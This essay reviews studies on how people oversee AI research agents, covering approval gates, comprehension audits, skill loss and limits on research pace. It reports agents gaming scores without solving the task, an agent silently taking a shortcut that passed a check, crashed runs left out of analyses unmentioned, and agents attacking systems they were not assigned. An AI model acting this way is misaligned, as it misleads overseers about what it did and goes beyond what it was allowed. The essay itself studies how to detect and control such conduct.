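In the last row, only 16 runs of the constrained version count as failures, although 35 had no credible causal argument. Zhu and colleagues don't count a run as a failure if a person found the flaw and refused to publish, which probably explains most of the difference. This is a fair way to measure protection against bad claims, but a person who refused everything would have had a failure rate of zero. For a laboratory that wants usable studies, comparing the 65 percent with the 31 percent is more useful. The grading also may not have been fully blind, since only the version with gates could produce a record that ended in a human refusal.

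The drop from 72 to 16 percent is also the effect of all three rules together. To separate the gates from the prewritten code, Zhu and colleagues ran the system another 80 times on two of the datasets, 20 times in each combination. The table gives the share of runs that failed:

| | With human gates | Without human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

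Gates lowered the failure rate by 15 points when the code was prewritten and by 25 points when it wasn't, an average of 20. Prewritten code lowered it by 25 points with gates and 35 without, an average of 30. Gates therefore account for roughly two fifths of the total reduction in this smaller test. With so few runs, though, their average effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 40 points. The version with gates also had approval agents that the unconstrained version lacked, so even this share may not be entirely due to people.

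Gates and prewritten code each seem to partly make up for the absence of the other. Removing both did more harm than the two separate removals added together, so gates helped less when the code was already reliable. Zhu and colleagues instead read this result as a sign that the two complement each other, though they say the sample is too small to settle the matter.

The improvement was largest for the Qing registers, where failures fell from 88 to 16 percent. A search of the medical literature found only two papers mentioning that dataset, compared with more than 18,000 for UK Biobank, so the model's training data probably contained little about it. If gates help a model most on topics that are scarce in its training data, they should suit new research well. But each version was run only 25 times per dataset, so the differences between datasets could be due to chance.

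Zhu and colleagues also offer a formula for how much of a person's oversight effort should go to the gate at a given stage, with the rest going to general oversight of the project:

λ = (1/A) × ln(χnA / Z)

Here λ is the share of effort that goes to the gate, n is the number of candidate outputs the agent produces at that stage, and χ is higher when the candidates are closer in quality. A and Z are the productivity of effort at the gate and in general oversight, respectively. If χ is 2, A is 3 and Z is 2, the gate should get 37 percent of the effort when there is one candidate and 90 percent when there are five. If χnA is no greater than Z, the stage needs no gate. The formula assumes that extra candidates create a burden that only effort at the gate can reduce, and the experiment didn't test this assumption.

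The experiment also does not show that early decisions work better than late ones, because one of the three gates is a final review and the researchers always used all three together. In one of their examples, the system studied whether a rural health insurance scheme in China had reduced inflammation, using city residents as a comparison group. The question passed its gate, but a standard check then showed that the two groups had already been diverging before the scheme began, which ruined the comparison. The AI reviewers at first played this down, and the person in charge stopped the study only at the publication gate.

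### Choosing from an agent's list

*Atria Dawn* (2026) describes in unusual detail who made the decisions while a team built an AI model with the help of agents. It covers 769 task records from 56 participants. People made the final choice in 93.4 percent of decisions about goals, 85.5 percent of those about methods, and 81.9 percent of those about what counted as acceptable work.

In 55.4 percent of method decisions, however, an agent proposed the option and a person selected it. People did both in only about 30 percent. Each human prompt also covered more work over time. Among 22 participants, the median number of agent actions per prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5 in the four weeks to 4 September 2026.

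These shares depend on what participants reported, and people can report only the decisions they noticed. If an agent leaves out four crashed runs without saying so, it has made a choice about data, but nobody would have recorded it as a decision. Agents can make more of these choices as the number of actions per prompt grows, even if the human share of recorded decisions stays at 85 percent.

A researcher who chooses among options that an agent prepared controls only part of the decision. Suppose an agent considers forty ideas and shows a researcher the best three. Picking one idea out of forty takes about 5.3 yes-or-no questions. The agent settles about 3.7 of them by narrowing the list to three, and the researcher settles the other 1.6. This division of labour may be sensible if the 37 discarded ideas were poor. But if all three remaining ideas use the same misleading benchmark, the researcher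 can't fix the problem by choosing among them.

The researcher has more control if they can reject the whole list of options or add to it, and if they know enough to tell the options apart. In *Atria Dawn*, participants said that a third of the completed AI-assisted tasks were ones they could not have done without AI. People still chose the final goal in 95 percent of those tasks. Someone can sensibly choose a goal without knowing how to do the work, but choosing between two methods may require the knowledge they lack.

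The same records contain some evidence that people controlled the work and did much more than approve it. When a task ran into difficulty, people got it moving again in 76 percent of cases, mostly by adding context or by diagnosing the problem and changing the method. More than half of the agents' main outputs needed substantial revision. Still, the paper warns that people could end up able only to approve, because each decision now depends on more agent work than one person can inspect closely.

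Actively checking the work isn't enough to catch every defect either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose work could contain defects with no visible sign. Participants ran tests and looked at outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found defects much more often on some tasks than on others.

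A gate can make up for some of this by specifying what the person must see before choosing. For the filter, that would be every run the agent launched, including crashed ones. A laboratory could also have the researcher write down a measure of success before seeing the agent's proposals, and add to each list a few randomly chosen ideas that the agent had discarded. If researchers often preferred a discarded idea, the agent would be screening badly.

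### When people set only the measure

In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, people chose the problem and the scoring, and agents did nearly everything else. The question was how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, which is a small-scale version of people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. The weak model labels examples and the strong model trains on those labels, mistakes included. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

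share recovered = (result − weak model's score) / (strong model's best score − weak model's score)

The strong model's best score is the score it gets after training on correct answers. If the weak model scored 60 and the strong model could reach 80, a method that brought the strong model to 70 would recover half the gap.

According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers spent seven days improving four methods from earlier work and recovered 23 percent. Agents then worked for five more days and recovered 97 percent, at a cost of about $18,000. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes nine agents, all instances of Claude Opus 4.6, which each began with a deliberately vague direction and could share findings on a forum. The agents worked about 800 hours in total, while the researchers worked 112 if they kept eight-hour days. The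 comparison is therefore better evidence of what a laboratory can get for its money than of who does better research per hour.

One human decision, the choice of score, set the agents' goal for all 800 hours. The agents could try one idea after another because they could see from the score right away whether each had worked. But they also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, including some that Anthropic had not anticipated, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Anthropic concludes that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit.

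This supports having people approve the measure of success, but one decision at the start would not have been enough, because people learned how agents could exploit the score only by watching them do it. A laboratory could require a second decision after the first day of results, and withhold from the agents a test on a different model. The poor transfer to larger models isn't inevitable. In later experiments, published in August 2026, agents found a way to make a model less deceptive that also worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

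### Whether people choose the better next step

Human decisions during the work help only if they are good. Anthropic compared its researchers' choices with Claude's at 129 points in real research sessions from early 2026. It showed several models the work up to each point and asked what they would do next. Another instance of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the comparisons, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview won 64 percent.

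Anthropic chose points where the researcher had taken a detour, so the human choices were worse than usual. If these were the only 129 bad choices among 1,000, and the model's suggestion was better in 64 percent of them but in only 10 percent of the other 871, the model would have been better about 17 percent of the time overall. This example is hypothetical, and the real share could be much higher or lower. The comparison is better evidence that models are improving, since they all faced the same situations, though Claude was the judge and may have favoured answers that resemble its own.

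Even so, a model that often has a better idea when a researcher is about to make a mistake could be useful at a gate. The researcher could write down a choice, then ask the model to argue against it. Someone would still have to recognise when the model was right, before knowing how the session would turn out.

### Steering, monitoring and auditing in a biology laboratory

For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well agents handle ordinary research tasks. The laboratory had trouble steering the agents, monitoring them and auditing their work.

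The team had to decide how much of the scientific method to put in the agent's instructions. With short instructions, the agent had to fill in the method and could misread the task. Long instructions might supply so much of the solution that success no longer showed what the agent could do. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with short instructions, while long ones cost more to run. A laboratory that only wants a correct result needn't worry about giving too much help, but someone would still have to write out every detail, which takes much of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

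To monitor the work, the lead researcher used a simple plot of a fruit fly's leg movements. A walking fly alternates its left and right legs, so a person can see within seconds that something has gone wrong if the lines for the two sides rise and fall together. But the plot still looks plausible if every label is off by one video frame, an error an agent can introduce when it moves data between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one.

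The clearest case for auditing came from a task in which an agent had to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then combined them, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly was close to the group's average, so the agent's answer fell within the accepted range and passed. The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had reached its answer. A simple program could have caught it if the success measure had included a separate figure for each fly.

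Audits also take time. Passi and Singh mention a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about presidents' birthplaces. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take about half an hour. They argue that people can intervene usefully only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing and have some control over it, so a pause button is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Their evidence comes from one laboratory that was testing agents rather than relying on them, but the fly that stood in for the group is a good reason to keep later review, however carefully people plan the work.

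### Relaxing the gates

Approval gates take time as well as attention. An agent that reaches one at two in the morning may wait until nine, unless it has other work it can safely continue. Many developers and governments therefore favour graduated autonomy, in which agents need fewer approvals as they prove reliable, and people concentrate on actions that are risky or hard to reverse. Under Singapore's official framework for AI agents, for example, organisations should set checkpoints for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and user-defined limits.

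It is hard to decide what counts as proof that an agent is reliable. If people approved its last 60 data exclusions without changing any, the agent may be reliable, or they may have stopped looking. Independent audits are better evidence. By the rule of three, 60 audits that find no faults give 95 percent confidence that at most 5 percent of the agent's exclusions are faulty. If auditors catch only 70 percent of faults, that limit rises to about 7 percent. A laboratory that audited six exclusions a week would need ten weeks to complete 60 audits, and might have replaced the model by then.

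In practice, people may relax approvals without any such evidence. *Atria Dawn* reports that many of its researchers ran agents in modes that skip permission requests so that long runs wouldn't stall, and acknowledges that convenience decided how much freedom the agents had. A laboratory could allow this for work it can easily undo and still require a person's decision before a large training run, because an agent's good record on small experiments is weak evidence of how it will handle a step it has rarely taken and nobody can reverse.

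## Whether people still understand the research, and how to test it

People's understanding of a contribution limits how well they can review it, audit it, or decide at a gate whether it should proceed. For these purposes, they understand it if they can explain what it does and why the team built it that way, predict how it might fail, and notice when it is wrong.

Suppose a colleague asks the researcher responsible for the web-page filter how it works and how well it did. The researcher has read the agent's summary twice. She replies that the filter drops pages that are more than 80 percent alike, that the agent tested it in thirty small training runs, and that it adds two points on the mathematics benchmark. But she can't answer when the colleague asks what result would have convinced her that the filter doesn't work. She doesn't know how much the score varies between runs with identical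 settings, so she can't say whether a gain of one point would have meant anything. She also doesn't know that the comparison leaves out four crashed runs, or that missing runs could reverse the result.

Someone who understands a conclusion knows what it depends on, and therefore what would change it. The colleague's second question is a better test than asking for a description, because the researcher could recite a wrong summary just as fluently.

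Reading the work doesn't guarantee understanding. An engineer can read every line of the filter's code without learning why the limit is 80 percent rather than 60. Having a summary on file doesn't guarantee understanding either. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes a stored answer as a resource that people still have to connect with their own abilities. The researcher is accountable for the filter whether or not she understands it.

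According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, how much understanding is enough depends on who needs it, what they need to understand, and why. The person deciding whether to use the filter in the next large training run has to know how uncertain the two points are. They don't need to know how the code compares two pages, but an engineer who has to repair the filter does.

*Cognitive Debt* (2026), a theoretical model of dependence on AI, defines cognitive debt as the stock of AI-assisted work that a person could not reproduce, verify or correct alone. People reduce the debt by, for example, deriving a result by hand or testing themselves without AI. For oversight, being able to verify and correct the work matters most, so the researcher doesn't need to be able to write the filter from scratch.

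### How people lose touch with automated work

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a job can leave people less able to do the part that remains. The machine handles the routine work, so operators get less practice and lose track of what the system is doing. They still have to step in when something unusual happens, which is when they most need that skill and awareness. "AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop" (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to people who supervise AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer".

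When a researcher launches thirty training runs herself and four crash, she reads the error messages and, over the years, learns which crashes are harmless. When an agent launches the runs, she misses both the crashes and the practice that would help her interpret later ones.

Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could make itself worse. Tired people approve work quickly if the explanation is fluent. If developers treat those approvals as signs of success when they train the next model, it may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that encourage people to approve even faster. This mechanism is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and have not observed it in a laboratory. Much of their other evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who supervise agents for a living.

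The best evidence on programming comes from Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 people who wrote Python code at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio as fast as they could. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which tested whether they understood Trio's main concepts and could read and find errors in code that used it.

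People with the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of a possible 27. Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 17 percent, though 4.15 is about 15 percent of 27. With so few participants, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about one point to seven. The assistant did not make people significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But it did help people finish. Everyone who had it completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

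The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors, which is the skill a person most needs when checking an agent's code. People without the assistant ran into a median of three errors during the tasks and had to work out the causes themselves, while those with it ran into one. Shen and Tamkin suspect that dealing with these errors taught people how Trio works. They had not planned to compare types of question, so this result is weaker evidence than the overall gap.

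They also watched screen recordings and sorted the people with the assistant by how they had used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
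| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been better programmers to begin with. Still, it is encouraging that the two people in the last row had the best scores, even though they let AI write the code and took only four and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything. If a larger experiment confirmed this, a laboratory could keep most of the benefit of delegation by having people question the agent about its work afterwards.

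Staff at the laboratories also report losing touch with the work. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of work that models drive. He said he barely looks at raw code, and that colleagues increasingly depend on the models even to see what is going on. In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described a stage Anthropic was approaching in which Claude starts most of the agents and people step in only in exceptional cases. None of the stages he described includes a check that people understand the work.

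We can't tell how common the problem is from a few people who chose to speak. Someone who never looks at raw code may also understand an experiment very well from its design and results. Selsam's remark about ability and will is more worrying, because it concerns whether researchers could still take charge of the work if they had to.

### What an hour with a new library cannot show

Shen and Tamkin measured how much people learned about something new in about an hour, not whether experts lose what they already know over several years. A researcher with ten years' experience of training models may retain most of that knowledge, or may forget the details while becoming a better judge of results. The participants also had no reason to learn Trio for their jobs. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a larger effect than a chat assistant, since agents require less thought from the user, but the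 experiment did not include any agents.

Data on how people use AI at work can't fill this gap. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies can measure learning only on a small scale, while usage records cover large numbers of people but show only how they apply the skills they have. A laboratory's records might show that its staff complete more experiments every month, but not whether its new researchers could find a flaw in one.

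A laboratory could lose understanding through staff turnover even if no expert forgot anything. Suppose a fifth of its researchers leave each year, and their replacements have always worked with agents. After three years, only about half of the staff (0.8³, or 51 percent) would have learned the work without agents, and after six years about a quarter. Whether this would matter depends on how well the newcomers learn, which nobody has measured over such a period.

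People may learn to oversee agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, while an agent takes many steps that they have to follow and authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. These problems make adapting harder but not necessarily impossible, and some participants in the Trio experiment seem to have found a good way of working within the hour.

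Mitchell and colleagues also propose ways to preserve skills. People would regularly do their usual work without AI, write down their own view before seeing the agent's, and rotate between tasks. A laboratory would plant known errors in agents' output, and give people who missed them a break, other work or more training. It could also watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Timing reviews takes less work than planting errors, but staff who know they are being timed can leave the window open to make their reviews appear longer.

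### Whether there is a minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people need to retain a certain minimum of understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. For a particular field, role and way of using AI, it is the least understanding with which a person can still:

- verify an output by looking for contradictions and unsupported steps, and not just by asking whether it sounds right;
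- reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure;
- recognise when the work should stop or go to someone else.

Someone whose understanding falls below the threshold can still approve the work but can no longer govern it. This differs from automation bias, because even an alert and suspicious person can lack the knowledge to find out what went wrong. It also differs from losing the ability to do the job by hand. A programmer may forget a language's syntax and stay above the threshold if they know what the code must always do and how it can fail.

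Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse suddenly at the threshold. While an AI system works well, it makes up for what its users don't know, and nobody notices that they know less than before. When something unusual happens, the users have to work out which assumption failed, and many small losses of understanding then matter all at once. Better AI would not remove the problem, because people learn from failures and would see fewer of them.

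They argue for the sudden collapse but don't measure it, and their own description is compatible with a gradual decline. They say that strength in one of the three abilities can't make up for weakness in another. Suppose, then, that recovering from an unusual fault takes all three, and that a person succeeds at each independently:

P(recovery) = P(verify) × P(reconstruct) × P(recognise limits)

If each of the three abilities has a 90 percent chance of working, the person recovers 73 percent of the time. At 70 percent each, this falls to 34 percent, and at 50 percent each, to about 13 percent. Oversight gets worse much faster than any single ability, but it never suddenly stops working.

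If that is roughly right, nobody will find a natural threshold, and a laboratory would have to choose a pass mark based on the harm a missed fault could cause. A 34 percent chance of recovery might be acceptable for an internal dashboard but not for a large training run. Researchers could check for a sudden drop by testing staff without AI, planting faults in work the staff are responsible for, and seeing how their success at diagnosing the faults varies with their test scores.

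Lin and colleagues suggest tests for software engineers, such as diagnosing a deliberately inserted bug or tracing the causes of a past incident, again without AI. If staff fail, the organisation could change how they work with AI, narrow their role, or move the responsibility to people who can exercise it. Lin and colleagues also argue that if a job makes it impossible for anyone to understand the work, the people who designed the job should be accountable for the result.

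### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit that could stop a release. The people responsible for a contribution explain it, without AI help, to independent auditors. The audit tests what the team understands, not whether its work is good.

Ideally, the auditors would come from outside the laboratory and work inside it for months, with access to its code, plans and experiments. They have a fixed budget and choose some contributions for their importance or novelty, some to cover teams they have not audited, and some that show signs of inattention, such as vague instructions to agents or little inspection of the agents' output. They choose others at random to estimate how often teams fail.

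The auditors then study the contribution without telling the team. They may use AI to prepare, but they must know the work well enough to lead the discussion themselves. If the records already show good understanding, or the risk is low, they can drop the audit and write a short report saying why. They can't drop an audit they selected at random.

The team hears about the audit only when the auditors schedule the meeting, which should leave too little time to make up for a lack of understanding. The organisation decides who attends, but the auditors can call in anyone else who played a material part. If the meeting isn't held in time, the contribution faces the same restrictions as after a failure until the meeting takes place.

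A meeting might last up to ninety minutes. Team members can use software, including AI, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must disclose anything they learned only after finishing the contribution, because the auditors want to know what they understood when they accepted it. The team can divide the knowledge among its members, as long as someone knows each important part. If that person has left, those who build on that part get a limited time to learn it, about two months for an important system.

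The required depth depends on the topic:

| Required depth | Topics |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, how the team did the work and why |
| Familiarity | Key findings, analysis of results |
| Limited | What happens inside the model, root causes of its behaviour |

The middle row seems too lenient for research. Most potential problems with the web-page filter are in the analysis of its results, and someone who is only familiar with that analysis may not notice that it is unfair. The grading guide partly corrects this by requiring teams to know about failures and other anomalies in their results.

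A team passes if every part the auditors examined had somebody who could answer questions about it adequately. It gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for improvement, if the gap is in a less important part or was left by a departed colleague. It fails if it generally understands an important part poorly, or if there is even one important concept it doesn't understand.

The team can correct the draft report and then appeal to a review board. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, so that an appeal doesn't become a second chance to study. Any restrictions stay in force in the meantime.

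After a failure, the team stops developing the contribution, and the laboratory may not release anything that depends on it, even for internal testing, until the auditors have verified that the team understands it. A senior executive is responsible for making this happen. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authorisation to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases.

Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to improve understanding as well. They cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996) in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. The effect might be smaller in a laboratory where staff knew that auditors would examine only a tiny share of their work.

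### An audit of the web-page filter

Suppose auditors at the invented laboratory choose the filter because the next large training run is about to use it. They find 30 runs in the job scheduler's records but only 26 in the agent's analysis. On Monday they call the researcher and the engineer who worked on the filter to a meeting on Wednesday.

The auditors first ask why the filter drops pages at 80 percent similarity. The engineer explains that a limit of 60 percent also removed different solutions to the same exercise, and shows two examples. The engineer also knows what the filter does with an empty file and which kinds of near-identical pages it misses. The auditors have no concerns about the design or the code.

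They then ask how the team got a gain of two points. The researcher says that the agent compared fifteen runs with the filter and fifteen without. An auditor points out that the analysis includes only eleven runs with the filter. Neither of them knew this, and neither can say what happened to the other four, whether the filter might have caused the crashes, or how much the result depends on leaving those runs out. The researcher offers to ask the agent, but the rules don't allow it.

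The team passes on design and software but fails on process, because nobody could explain how the team reached its main finding. It also fails on the analysis of results, because nobody knew about the missing runs. The two-point gain is the only reason to use the filter, so this is a central gap and the contribution fails as a whole. The laboratory can't release a model trained with the filter, so it postpones the training run. The team reads the crash reports, finds that the filter used too much memory, fixes the problem and repeats the four runs. The gain shrinks to half a point. At a follow-up meeting the team can explain all this, and the auditors lift the restrictions. The laboratory may still decide that half a point is too small a gain to justify using the filter.

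If the researcher had known about the four crashes, blamed a faulty machine and gone ahead without checking because of a deadline, the team would probably have passed. Bodkin and colleagues give a similar example, in which an engineer gets an odd benchmark result, repeats the run and reports only the second result. The engineer admits that they can't justify leaving out the first run. The team passes because the engineer knows what happened and what remains unexplained, and the auditors only recommend more rigour.

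Bodkin and colleagues keep errors of scientific judgement out of the grade so that it measures only understanding and teams have less reason to hide their problems. This makes sense for tracking whether people still understand the research. But a pass then isn't evidence that a result is correct, so the laboratory still needs someone to review it. Auditors may also find it hard to separate errors of judgement from gaps in understanding, since some would surely fail an engineer who couldn't justify discarding a run.

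### Objections to comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues say that no team has to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the industry knows. This answers most of the objection that it is unfair to examine people on neural networks, which nobody fully understands. The researcher could have known which runs the analysis included without knowing why near-identical pages make a model worse at mathematics. In some cases, though, a team could present its own ignorance as everyone's, for example by saying that training runs sometimes crash and nobody knows why.

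Teams might also cram for the meeting. The short notice limits this, and the auditors look for records made during the work and ask follow-up questions that a rehearsed answer doesn't cover. In another example from Bodkin and colleagues, a team gives good answers about a system that runs experiments and automatically promotes the best model. An auditor then asks what happens to a run that stops early. The team lead says the system leaves it out, but the code fills in the missing scores with typical values, so an unfinished run could win. Colleagues had reviewed every code change to that system. The Claude Fable model drafted this fictional example, which illustrates the method but doesn't show that it works. Cramming at least leaves someone who understands the contribution, but it would hide how many teams had accepted work they didn't yet understand.

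Auditors who depend on a laboratory for income or access may hesitate to fail it, especially when failing it would delay an important release. Proposed remedies include rotating the auditors and having a board oversee them. The strongest would legally require laboratories to undergo audits by people they don't choose. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that few organisations have the expertise to do the audits, that there are few laboratories to hire them, and that their independence is in doubt while laboratories take part voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, but neither has promised to let them test what staff understand.

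An audit could also produce scapegoats. Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they couldn't understand or control. The proposal makes the whole team responsible for understanding the work and forbids discipline or worse performance reviews after a failure, but a team that delays a major release will probably lose standing anyway. Making an executive responsible for the remedy helps more, because executives can reduce how much work a team has to accept.

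Competition gives laboratories a reason to weaken the audits over time. Bodkin and colleagues answer that independent auditors and published results would expose any weakening, that leaders have their own reasons to want to know what their staff no longer understand, and that a legal requirement covering all laboratories would work best. Without such a requirement, a laboratory that halts its releases is delayed while its competitors continue, so voluntary audits are most likely to be weakened when they would matter most.

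Some researchers want to automate AI research completely, which would make human understanding unnecessary. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate on its own, and that people should stay in charge until someone makes a strong case that giving up control is safe. The argument for full automation would be stronger if tests with planted faults showed that AI reviewers caught nearly all of them, including faulty analyses.

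Bodkin and colleagues estimate that 22 of these audits would take two full-time auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours, plus about 150 hours from laboratory staff. Each audit would therefore take roughly 50 hours, half of what the invented laboratory's five reviewers have in a week. The laboratory's agents would finish about 7,800 contributions in those three months, so the audits could cover only a very small share. Even if the auditors chose all 22 contributions at random and every team passed, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that nobody understood well enough at most about 13 percent of all contributions. The estimate also leaves out the cost of delayed releases, which could be much larger than the labor cost.

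In their October 2026 paper, Bodkin and colleagues report no trial of the audits and describe the grading guide as immature. They propose a pilot of about 22 audits at a leading laboratory, with no power to stop a release. The pilot would count small gaps in understanding as well as failures, which may be rare. They accept that if auditors found hardly any gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work well or the audits were bad at detecting ignorance. A laboratory could test the audits by including a few contributions from teams it knew had relied on a summary and checking whether the auditors noticed.

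Two auditors would also grade each meeting separately, and the pilot would succeed on this point if they agreed at least 90 percent of the time. That target is too easy to reach if most grades are passes. Two auditors who each passed 95 percent of topics at random would agree about 90 percent of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). A better measure would be how often they agree about the topics that at least one of them failed.

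## Limiting the pace of research to what people can oversee

If a laboratory can't review work as fast as its agents produce it, it can slow the agents down. A pace limit is a rule that holds back research, or the use of its results, until people have caught up. A laboratory could apply the limit all the time, or only when some measurement suggests that oversight is weakening.

### Three limits compared

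Suppose that 240 of the invented laboratory's 600 weekly contributions are high-stakes, meaning that they would change the next large training run. Five percent of them are faulty, the same share as in the rest. The five reviewers can examine 200 contributions a week and catch 70 percent of the faults in them. The laboratory could:

- cap all output at 200, so that people review everything;
- cap high-stakes output at 200 and let the other 360 contributions through unreviewed;
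- let agents finish all 600, but keep high-stakes work out of training until somebody has reviewed it.

| Rule | Finished each week | Faulty contributions put into use | High-stakes ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, random review | 600 | 23 | 9.2 |
| No limit, high-stakes work reviewed first | 600 | 23 | 5 |
| Cap on all output, same mix of work | 200 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Cap on high-stakes output | 560 | 21 | 3 |
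| Bar on use in training | 600 | 21 | 3 |

The cap on all output gives the most protection but loses the most useful work, because the laboratory gives up 400 contributions a week, about 380 of which would have been sound. The loss in value may be less than two thirds, since people would drop the least promising projects first. The agents could also use the spare computing time to repeat experiments, including the web-page filter's four crashed runs. But teams could get around the cap by bundling three changes into one contribution, and reviewers could raise it to 600 by spending only ten minutes on each. A cap therefore needs a minimum standard of review, such as catching 70 percent of planted faults.

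A cap on high-stakes work reduces output by only 40 contributions a week, but it prevents fewer faults than it seems to, because reviewing high-stakes work first, without a cap, already cuts the faults in that work from 9.2 to 5. Adding the cap lowers that to 3. Most of this further reduction depends on labeling contributions correctly. If the laboratory mistook a tenth of its high-stakes contributions for routine ones, faults under the cap would rise from 3 to 4.2.

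Barring unreviewed work from training lets through the same number of faults without giving up any work at the start. It also lets people choose among finished results instead of plans. However, 40 contributions join the queue every week, about two of them faulty, and agents may build on their results before anyone has reviewed them. The rule also doesn't prevent harm that agents do while they work. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* mentions the OpenAI agents that attacked systems nobody had told them to target. Even so, this is probably the easiest of the three rules to accept, because it applies at the step that is hardest to undo.

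### Making new models wait

A pace limit can also apply to models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. According to NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026), a company that had trained a new advanced model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make later models more capable. Safety and alignment testing could be exempt. Anthropic has started a trial with a 14-day wait. Bodkin and colleagues cite an earlier proposal by Lifland and colleagues for a similar delay and for caps on the computing power used for capabilities research.

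Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Even if training took no time, a chain in which each model helps build the next could add only about four models a year with a 90-day wait, six with a 60-day wait, and 26 with a 14-day wait. Training a leading model takes long enough that a 14-day wait will hardly slow the chain, so the main benefit of Anthropic's trial is time to study the new model.

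None of this reduces the volume of work. While the new model was on hold, agents running on the old one would still finish 600 contributions a week, and the backlog would grow by 800 in 14 days. The five reviewers would have 200 hours over those 14 days. They could spend 50 of those hours on a test that plants faults in the new model's work, to learn which of its mistakes they miss, but they couldn't also clear the queue.

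### What could trigger a limit

A permanent limit costs something even when people oversee the work well. The alternative is to set a level of some measurement at which the limit starts. Chan and colleagues propose several measures that could serve, though they don't say what level would be too high or too low. The triggers in this table are illustrations:

| Measure | Possible trigger | Weakness |
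|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | People more often adopt an AI system's recommendation with hardly any changes | Researchers may understate the role of AI |
| Researchers' time | Hours of review fall while output rises | Hours don't show how much attention people paid |
| Retrospectives on missed defects | More defects surface after work has gone into use | Defects can take months to surface |
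| Subversion incidents | Agents sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour more often | Agents may escape detection |
| Permission lists | Agents gain the right to take a significant step without approval | Staff may not follow the written rules |

A laboratory could collect some of this with little effort. The form people already complete before a training run could include a few more questions about whether an AI system supplied the options and what oversight it received. Software could sort researchers' on-screen activity into categories such as writing code or reviewing an agent's output. For each incident, staff would record how they detected it and whether the agent seemed to pursue a goal or had only misunderstood its instructions.

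Chan and colleagues warn that many of their measures lag because they record automation only after it has happened. If the share of faulty contributions doubled from 5 to 10 percent, and it took eight weeks for enough defects to surface for anyone to notice, the agents would have finished 4,800 contributions by then, including 240 more faulty ones than usual. The measures could also fail to show a sudden change. If people still did only one task, such as setting the direction of research, automating it would barely change the figures but might speed up everything else.

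Permission lists lag least, because someone has to grant a permission before an agent can use it. The length of the review queue is known daily, and a planted-fault test can show that reviewers have become careless before anyone discovers the real faults they missed. The invented laboratory might therefore stop new high-stakes work whenever the queue exceeded two weeks of review or reviewers caught fewer than 60 percent of planted faults. A raw count of incidents would be a poor trigger, because a laboratory that improved its monitoring would find more incidents and have to slow down.

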